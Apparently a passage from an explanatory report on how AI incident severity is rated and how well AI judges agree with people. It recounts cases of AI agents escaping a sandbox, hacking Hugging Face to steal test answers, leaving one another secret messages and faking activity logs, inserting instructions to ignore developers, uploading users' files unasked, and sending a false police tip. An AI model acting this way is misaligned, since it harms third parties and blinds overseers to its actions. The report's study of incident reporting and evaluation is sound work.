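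A second auditor is also useful in different ways for the two kinds of disagreement. When both auditors have rated the same weakness, the retailer can average their ratings or ask them to discuss the difference. When only one has found it, there is no second rating to average, and the second audit is useful because it makes the list longer. To measure both kinds of disagreement, the retailer could keep two audit teams apart until each has delivered its list, merge the lists, and then have each team rate every weakness, including those that only the other team found.

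## How the severity of AI incidents is classified

An incident team often has to choose a severity level on the first day, when it knows little, and that level may determine how soon it has to tell a regulator. Two audit teams, by contrast, can take weeks to compare their lists of weaknesses.

Nobody seems to have given the same AI incident to several response teams and measured how closely their severity ratings agreed. The available evidence comes from incidents in 2026 that companies, officials and lawyers judged differently, and from projects that classify incidents using public reports.

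### From the first alert to a reporting duty

If a real stranger uses the courier story and the known leak grows from one record to four thousand, triage goes roughly like this:

1. Intake: A customer complains that a stranger knows her order history. Whoever reads the complaint sends it to customer service, to the engineers who fix bugs, or to the security team.
2. Partial facts: The security team has searched only the last day's email log, so it knows of just one record.
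3. First level: Joel, who is on call, rates the incident Moderate.
4. Revision: A search of older logs turns up the rest, and Joel raises the level to Critical.
5. Reporting duty: The level, or a legal test that works like one, determines whom the retailer has to tell and by when.

For developers of the most powerful AI models, the last step can begin before the second is finished. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets reporting deadlines that depend on severity. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The longest deadline is 15 days. All of them run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

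A team therefore has to judge severity to know how long it has to investigate. If it first treats an event as a 15-day case and learns on day eight that its model broke into another company's servers, it may already be three days late. The code partly allows for this by letting developers submit an incomplete first report, as long as they record that facts are missing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

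The initial decision about whether an event counts as an incident can matter more than any later step. In May 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had treated this as research because it had historically handled misalignment (models acting in ways their developers didn't intend) as a research question and described it in publications such as system cards. When its agents broke into another company two months later, OpenAI followed its procedure for security incidents. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. But that deadline has little effect if the people who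 first see an event don't consider it an incident.

### The Hugging Face breach under two laws

The other company was Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

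California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on these models.

The table compares the two legal tests. The California column is from *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025). The EU column combines the reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes.

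| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to people | Death or bodily injury, if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorized access to its weights | Death, or "serious harm to a person's health" |
| Other damage | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Serious harm to property or the environment", or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
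| Without either | A model deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| Link to the harm | "Results in", "causing" | "Directly or indirectly leads to" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so in California only the provision on deception could apply. It has three conditions, which Arnold and Llerena assessed in July:

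- The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. At that point, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably qualifies, because OpenAI was testing for hacking in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
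- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They consider this the hardest condition to meet.

The case for deception became stronger in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation showing that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had given his answer more than two weeks earlier, so he may not have had all the facts. His office doesn't seem to have changed its position since. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

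More facts might not settle the third condition. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the type of conduct, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. The agents did both. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the breach caused far less harm than that. Because the law doesn't explain how large an increase in risk is "material", one assessor could reasonably conclude that a catastrophe now looks materially more likely, while another could conclude that breaking in to get test answers is weak evidence of that.

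The EU definition has much lower thresholds for harm, but it doesn't clearly cover the breach either. Fischer and Presta argue in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the breach may not qualify, because the attack caused no injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious property damage. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The agents did access some private data, which could support a claim that fundamental rights were infringed, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

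The outcomes probably differ mainly because the code of practice that OpenAI signed includes the phrase "serious cybersecurity breach", which isn't in the Act's definition. The European Commission has also issued non-binding guidance that serious incidents include such breaches. SB 53 has no equivalent. The only unauthorized access it mentions is to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and it requires companies to report that access only if it "results in death or bodily injury". According to the San Francisco Public Press, California lawmakers weakened an earlier provision on hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurs.

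The two outcomes also came from different assessors. California officials said that a company had no duty to report, whereas in the EU the company itself decided to report. A cautious company might report an incident that falls below the threshold. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that the Act does cover them. More detailed draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) doesn't help answer this question, because it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves out the duty in Article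 55.

An incident can be serious and still fall below California's threshold. The state's attorney general announced an investigation of the same breach, and OpenAI called it the most severe event of its kind it had seen. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition for laws that take effect in 2027, so a similar incident could fall below the threshold there too.

Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a developer to establish the most disputed facts before it has to report anything, even though reports are meant to supply those facts. They would make unexpected events and safety failures reportable even if nobody is hurt. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends including near misses. Hoefer reports that US federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

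Regulators would learn about more failures this way, but assessors would probably agree less often about what to report. Whether an injury was reasonably foreseeable is much more a matter of opinion than whether anyone was injured.

### How OpenAI decides when to disclose

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a process for publishing cases of misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

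| Track | Target for publication |
| --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer |

OpenAI's tracks depend on how much investigation a case still needs rather than how severe it is. A trivial case and an alarming one can both be ready in six days if the facts are clear. If an agent breaks into another company, the case will probably go on the slowest track because it involves a third party. The EU code, by contrast, generally sets shorter deadlines for more serious incidents. A developer can follow both, since OpenAI's targets are for telling the public and the code's deadlines are for telling the regulator. OpenAI may also publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

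Two reviewers could agree on how serious a case is and still choose different tracks if one wants to check more logs before publishing. Between the first two tracks, choosing the slower one delays publication by six business days. A disagreement over whether to disclose at all matters more. OpenAI says it favors transparency when a case's significance is uncertain, and that employees who are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. It also says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

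The first six cases show how hard a common standard would be to write. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, models uploaded a user's files to public hosting services without asking. The altered summaries look worse as a failure of control, but the uploads could do more direct harm to a customer.

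### Small effects and unacceptable events

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

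In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that the police called the roughly two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had described the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal.

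Anthropic called the consequences of what its models did "minimal", while the police called the time it took to find and report the tip "unacceptable". These are judgments of different things, so both can be right, and they shouldn't be counted as two assessors' ratings of the same thing. The prime minister made both kinds of judgment about a single event without contradicting himself.

The delays also had different causes. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, which suggests weak monitoring. In Australia, at least a month passed after OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A form with a single box for severity would not record this difference, and an assessor who was angry about the delay might rate the incident as more severe than its consequences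 alone would justify.

Other disputes are about facts. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. If the agents' logs showed an attempted attack, people on both sides would probably raise their severity ratings.

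OpenAI accepts that its agents used the German wiki as a message board, and the dispute is mainly over whether that was a research finding or an incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report on either RubyGems or the wiki, and suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That could be true of the wiki, but for RubyGems, OpenAI might apply the same definition as its critics and dispute what happened.

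Outsiders can't always tell which kind of disagreement they are seeing. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of the Hugging Face episode, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report is therefore much more useful for rating what the agents did than for rating how OpenAI handled the episode.

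### Rating incidents from public reports

Researchers who study incidents in bulk usually have even less information than a response team, since they work from news stories and other public reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. The model rates each incident on the 13 types of harm in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which include physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, using five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

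MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figure and says the article on this comparison is forthcoming. The claim is hard to interpret without a figure, because experts sometimes agree very little, as the three psychiatrists did on severity.

Agreeing with a consensus should also be easier than agreeing with one expert, because some of the experts' errors cancel out. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.50 and their errors are independent, either expert's ratings would have a correlation of about √0.50 = 0.71 with the average of a large panel. A model whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.50 with that average would be doing worse than either expert. These numbers are only illustrative, because MIT's experts may have reached their consensus another way, such as through discussion.

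The scale could make agreement look high. Raters assign Negligible to every type of harm that an incident is not reported to have caused. If an incident causes two types of harm, two raters who both assign Negligible to the other 11 will agree on 85% of the ratings, even if they disagree about both harms that occurred. The forthcoming article would be more informative if it reported agreement separately for harms that at least one rater placed above Negligible.

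An earlier version of the tracker's data also had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a copy from June 2026, in which the model had given each of 1,498 incidents these three ratings for each of ten types of harm, or 44,940 ratings in all. Unlike a single severity level, separate ratings distinguish harm that occurred from harm a rater only suspects. But inferred harm depends on what the rater imagines, so overall agreement could be high even if agreement on inferred harm is poor.

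The OECD also runs an incident monitor with AI-generated labels. In August 2026, the monitor classified OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on catastrophic risks as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't yet, although no AI system had malfunctioned (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). A count of the monitor's hazards therefore includes some management decisions as well as dangerous behavior by AI systems.

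Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, took most of their cases from that monitor but had people classify them. They collected 1,331 incidents involving children and recorded the type of harm and the main failure behind it, though not a severity level. To measure agreement, they compared two researchers' independent codes for 150 randomly chosen incidents:

| What the researchers coded | Agreement |
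| --- | --- |
| Category of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Main failure | Alpha 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Kappa 0.58 |

The first two figures are good enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, because the difference often depends on a person's intentions, which news reports may not reveal.

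The worst-case flag is the closest of the three to a severity rating. Researchers used it when they couldn't confirm from a report whether harm had fully occurred. Its lower kappa could mean that people find it harder to agree about what might have happened, but if researchers flagged few incidents, that alone would lower kappa.

Even the type of harm can be hard to code. In one of the study's examples, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms because there was no bodily injury. An assessor who focused on what the armed officers might have done could have chosen physical harm instead, and would probably have given the incident a much higher severity level.

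## How AI models compare with people as severity raters

MIT's tracker uses a language model to rate incidents because there are too many for people to read, and developers use models to rate safety findings for the same reason. Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2, 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible security flaws in open-source software and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Many of the rest probably have only the model's severity rating.

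### How an LLM judge reaches a rating

Suppose the retailer adds a model to its panel of assessors. An engineer writes a prompt that includes instructions for the task, the rubric and the evidence, such as the tester's report and the transcript of the courier story. The model responds with a short rationale and a severity level, and a program called a parser extracts the level. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, the engineer may run it several times and take the median level.

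Each of these choices can change the rating. If the engineer supplies only the report, the model has to guess whether the agent can reach saved payment cards, just as Marta and Joel did. The parser can also affect results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But when the parser couldn't read a model's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers didn't log how often this happened, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

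Thresholds also affect the results when the rater is a model. Bloom, Anthropic's tool for testing whether a model shows a chosen behavior, has a judge score each conversation out of 10 and counts those that score 7 or more. If the judge scored every conversation one point lower, those that now score 7 would no longer count.

### Agreement with itself, with other models and with people

Suppose the retailer's judge rates the leak Moderate all ten times, and a judge model from another company also rates it Moderate, while Marta rates it Critical and Joel rates it Important. A developer could call the retailer's judge reliable because its ratings are consistent or because it agrees with the other model, even though it agrees with neither person.

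A model's agreement with itself across runs is the easiest kind to measure because it needs no other rater, human or AI, but it isn't always high. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security vendor Tenable, reports that the number of flaws the model found and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs.

Running an AI judge again adds little when its answers are already consistent. Yang and colleagues repeatedly asked each model which of two answers was better. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors on different runs was at least 0.94 on one dataset, so a model that got a question wrong once nearly always got it wrong again. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time on a single run and 48.2% of the time when the researchers took the majority answer from five runs.

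Repeated runs also use the same prompt each time, so they don't show how much a rating depends on the prompt's layout. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models in the study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) introduces a tool that tests judges on inputs with altered formatting, wording and length, because agreement with people on a small validation set doesn't show how a judge will handle such changes.

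### Ranking the harmfulness of smaller models

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared large models with human raters in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* Seventeen pairs of graduate students each took 60 prompts likely to draw out harmful content and gave them to three small models. For each prompt, the pair ranked the three responses from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful), with 0 for any response that wasn't harmful. After data cleaning, 984 prompts remained. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then rated the same responses using the same criteria.

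Kappa and alpha don't suit these ratings because each rating's meaning depends on the other two in its set. A 1 marks the least harmful response in a set rated 1, 2, 3, but the most harmful in a set rated 0, 0, 1. Atil and colleagues instead used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many items two rankings share at the top, then in the top two, and so on.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
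| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | | 0.70 |

Atil and colleagues describe the models' agreement with people as low to moderate. The scores aren't corrected for chance, so each is hard to interpret on its own. Two random rankings of three items, with no ties or zeros, would overlap by 0.67 on average if each depth counted equally. The study's rankings did include ties and zeros, so 0.67 isn't its chance level. Differences between pairs of raters are more informative than any single score, and all three models clearly agreed more with one another than with the students.

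Two of the researchers, acting as experts, also rated 85 of the prompts. Their ratings had an overlap of 0.66 with the students' ratings, 0.57 with Sonnet's, and less with those of the other two models. Sonnet's overlap with the students on these prompts was 0.67, so the students were about as close to the best model as to the experts.

The students also found harm more often than the models did. The gap was smallest for responses from one small model, where the students rated 61% as harmful and Sonnet rated 56% as harmful. All three AI judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

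### Why success is easier to judge than severity

Models match people much more closely on whether a jailbreak worked. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that splits this judgment into parts. One model breaks the harmful question into at most five smaller questions and gives each a weight. Other models discard irrelevant sentences from the response and match the rest to the smaller questions. A judge scores the answer to each question on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores. For example, if the answers to three questions with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 score 1, 0.5 and 0, the total is 0.65.

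A total of 0.25 or less counts as failure, 0.75 or more as success, and anything between as partial success. The researchers labeled 400 responses by hand to test the system. The system matched 98.5% of their labels when partial successes counted as successes, but 86.3% when partial success was a separate category.

These percentages correspond to 6 and 55 mismatches. Both versions use the same threshold for failure, so the other 49 mismatches must all be between partial and full success. The system nearly always distinguished useless responses from useful ones, and most of its mismatches were over how useful a response was.

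A scale with four severity levels has three boundaries, and two raters can disagree about findings near any of them, while a yes-or-no question has only one boundary. For jailbreaks, that boundary often separates a refusal or an empty answer from real instructions, which is usually easy to see. To rate severity, a judge also has to predict what someone would do with the instructions. JADES doesn't include this prediction. It weights each part by how much it matters to the attacker's goal, so a complete answer about a petty theft could score 1.

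But a yes-or-no label leaves out information needed to rate severity, such as whether an attack succeeded fully or only partly. When Chu and colleagues applied JADES to five well-known attacks, at most a quarter of each attack's successes were full.

Comparing a model's severity ratings with yes-or-no human judgments tests only one boundary on the scale. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model rated the harm in simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 5, and two experts who hadn't seen its ratings labeled each of 100 of the conversations as harmful or not harmful. When scores of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the model agreed with the experts' individual and consensus verdicts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The experts didn't rate severity, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have separated a 3 from a 5 as the model did.

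### Claude Mythos Preview and the security contractors

The largest comparison of a model's severity ratings with people's covers software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 198 flaws that the model found and rated and expert contractors then reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

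The 98% is less impressive than it looks. On a scale of low, medium, high and critical, a judge that rated every flaw high would be within one level of the contractors on every flaw except those they rated low. It would be harder to reach the 89% this way, but nobody can calculate kappa without knowing how many flaws were rated at each level.

A larger set of results a month later was less favorable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and that security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, then assessed. The assessors found that 1,587 were real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, so they lowered about 31% of the real flaws to medium or low. Exact agreement on the real flaws was therefore at most 69%, and it may have been lower because some flaws may have moved between high and critical.

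Some of that drop would occur even if the model did not tend to exaggerate. A group chosen for its high ratings includes flaws the model overrated by chance and leaves out those it underrated. A second assessor will therefore lower more ratings than they raise. To tell whether the model exaggerates, the firms would also need to reassess a random sample of flaws it rated medium or low.

Ratings also fell in a smaller comparison. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports an analysis by the security company Echo of 27 flaws with public identifiers. The model had overrated 13 flaws and underrated one, compared with independent CVSS scores and the project maintainers' ratings. Only one of the eight flaws it had rated Critical kept that rating. Most of the 27 had started at High or Critical, so selection probably explains some of the drop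 here too. Maintainers might also play down flaws in their own software, although vendors' CVSS scores showed no such tendency.

Two of the downgrades have a clearer explanation. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing workflows, as Critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or Low, because an attacker would already need to hold a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as Critical. An outside firm rated it High, and the maintainers rated it Medium because the attack needs administrator-level access and only lets the attacker read data. A model working from source code may lack information about who normally holds such credentials.

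### Whether the contractors saw the model's rating

The 89% agreement would be weaker evidence that the model rates severity well if the contractors had seen its rating before choosing their own. People who start from someone else's number tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. For example, contractors might match the model 70% of the time without seeing its ratings. If seeing them led contractors to accept two thirds of the ratings they would otherwise have disagreed with, agreement would rise to 90%, even though the model's ratings were no better.

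Anthropic hasn't said whether the contractors could see the model's severity rating when they made their own. Carlini and colleagues write that the contractors agreed with "the original severity assigned by the model", and Project Glasswing's update says that the firms "re-assess" severity. Both phrases are consistent with the contractors having seen the rating. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Claude's rating goes on the main report before any outside review, but not whether it is removed before the firms receive the report.

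Hiding the model's rating from contractors might not prevent anchoring, because some titles in Anthropic's public list of flaws include a severity, such as "[SECURITY: critical]" or a CVSS score. If the model wrote those titles, contractors could learn its rating by reading them. The firms downgraded enough findings in May to show that they weren't simply approving the model's ratings, but anchoring could still have prevented other downgrades.

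Anthropic could measure how much the model's rating anchors the firm's by removing the model's rating from a random half of the reports and comparing agreement in the two halves. Outsiders could calculate kappa from Anthropic's public ledger, which shows Claude's and the firm's ratings side by side for many flaws, but they couldn't tell how much of the agreement came from anchoring.

### How a consistent judge can be wrong

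A judge that gives the same rating every time may be repeating the same mistake. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) looked for such patterns in nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated the hate speech comments from Kennedy and colleagues' study by answering the same ten questions as the human annotators. Sachdeva and Boudol also used that study's Rasch model, which estimates each rater's strictness.

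All nine models chose the more hateful answers more readily than the median person did. But on the questions about dehumanizing language, violence and genocide, they generally chose those answers less readily than their overall strictness would predict. They seem to have read these questions more literally than people did. Subtracting a constant to correct for strictness would therefore leave errors on the gravest comments, where a severity rating matters most.

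The models' agreement with one another didn't reveal this. On the violence question, their alpha was 0.758, which would pass Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Yet the steps between the five possible answers were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one of the middle answers was never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment, so a higher answer didn't reliably indicate the next step up in hatefulness. Alpha can't detect this because it only compares the answers that raters gave.

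Scores based on the models' ratings still put the comments in nearly the same order as scores based on people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Ratings like these are therefore better suited to ordering findings than to applying a release threshold.

AI judges can rate too leniently or too harshly, depending on the task or the model. Atil and colleagues' judges found harm less often than people did, whereas Sachdeva and Boudol's found it more readily. Among 33 models, more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for flagging comments (a correlation of 0.52), and models from the same developer could differ a lot. If the retailer replaced its judge with a newer model, the average severity rating might fall even though the findings were no less serious. Rating the same set of old findings with both models would reveal the shift.

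Sachdeva and Boudol also found that reversing the order of the rubric's ten questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing an answer one step more hateful fell by almost half. These were the four least capable models, so the problem may shrink as AI judges improve.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Using several models seems an obvious remedy, but like human raters they may share errors. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

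effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, n judges count as n. If it is 1, they count as one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated it for several panels that had to pick the better of two responses. The results below are for 300 pairs from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Panel | Judges | ρ | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
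| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 68% | 67% |
| Smaller open-weight models | 5 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 65% | 69% |
| All 11 | 11 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71% |

The three leading models from three different companies amounted to 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote did no better than their average member. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to help much. On a general benchmark, errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller one was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number of independent judges. But the mixed panel wasn't always the most accurate. Its majority vote was right 92% of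 the time on that benchmark, against 93% for the three leading models.

Adding more AI judges soon stops helping because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. The nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation couldn't raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

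Models may share errors because developers train them on similar data in similar ways, although neither study establishes the cause. Judges rating severity also read the same report, so they all lack any information it leaves out.

Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with people rather than mistakes. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 annotators as correct for each item, so nine models that sided with a large minority were all marked wrong. Even where the minority view is defensible, a panel of models that unanimously adopts it would hide that people are divided.

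*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) also found no gain from a panel. It compared three models with a human consensus on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. Agreement varied widely by question, from 0.97 on whether a response failed to refer the user to help, which is easy to spot, to 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs.

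### Judges in automated alignment audits

Developers increasingly use models to audit other models for misaligned behavior. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic developed, one model simulates situations that might lead the audited model to misbehave, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

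Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, tested models that score the severity of actions by AI coding agents. Averaging scores from models from several companies consistently beat running one model several times, and two cheap models together often beat a single run of an expensive one. Anthropic's models gave especially similar scores, so adding a second one to the average helped little.

That is more encouraging than the results for panels above, but Apollo's reference scores came from a review that used several models. An average of several models' scores may match them partly because both share the same errors. Various leading models matched Apollo's own assessments in the vast majority of cases, but no single model did in every case.

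A judge may also be lenient toward models related to it. If training has left a Claude judge and a Claude agent with the same blind spot, the judge may give a low severity score to behavior that the agent failed to recognize as wrong. To test for this, people would have to rate transcripts from Claude and other models without knowing which model produced them, because a gap between the judge's average scores for the two groups could reflect a real difference in behavior. If the judge's scores fell further below the human ratings for Claude's transcripts than for the others, that would be evidence of leniency.

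## Which rubrics and procedures improve agreement

Adding human or model assessors doesn't help much if each reads the rubric differently. The retailer can also change the rubric or how Marta, Joel and Ruth use it. Few studies have measured how such changes affect severity ratings, and most of those studies are small.

### Levels with concrete anchors

An anchored level has a description concrete enough to check a finding against. In CISA's *SSVC Calculator*, a tool for prioritizing software flaws, the top level of harm applies if any one of several conditions is met, such as "multiple fatalities likely" or the possible collapse of an election or financial system. A lower level includes psychological harm widespread and serious enough to need counseling or therapy, which gives assessors some way to rate a kind of harm that many scales leave out.

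The largest measured improvement in agreement was between AI graders. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models graded how much it matters if an AI-written clinical note omits a particular fact. Without a rubric, two models from the same family gave the same grade 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. With an anchored rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66. The pairs differed, so the rubric's exact contribution is unknown, but models from the same family would normally agree at least as well as models from different families.

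The rubric also made both graders harsher, which may not have been an improvement. For *One note in three* (2026), the physician who wrote the rubric used it to grade 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. The physician agreed with the models on 14 facts, but graded only three of the models' seven critical facts as critical. Unfamiliarity with the rubric can't explain the difference.

Anchors also tend to leave out things their writers know. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes rubrics that researchers developed with community members. When a co-author who hadn't worked directly with them applied the rubrics, agreement with another annotator varied widely between objects and was especially low for the guide cane. Community members had relied on visual details that the written criteria didn't mention.

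Anchors take time to write, and a new kind of finding may not resemble any of them. They also don't guarantee agreement. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses had anchored levels on screen and still agreed poorly about severity.

### Splitting severity into narrower questions

Teachers face a similar choice when they mark essays. They can give one overall grade with a holistic rubric, or use an analytic rubric to score qualities such as argument and use of evidence separately and then combine the scores. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies in *The use of scoring rubrics* and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic and accompanied by examples or rater training. They also concluded that a rubric doesn't by itself make judgments valid.

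Narrower questions help assessors agree by making them consider the same things. Some AI safety tests use very narrow questions. For example, *FORTRESS* (2025) has four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of its 500 adversarial prompts.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated methods for judging whether a jailbreak worked. JADES, which splits the harmful question into parts, agreed most closely with human judgments on both datasets. HarmBench's classifier, which gives a single yes-or-no verdict, also agreed consistently well, so an automated method can match human judgments well without splitting the question.

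More questions take longer to answer, and a badly chosen one, such as the Scope question in CVSS, just moves the disagreement.

### Fewer levels

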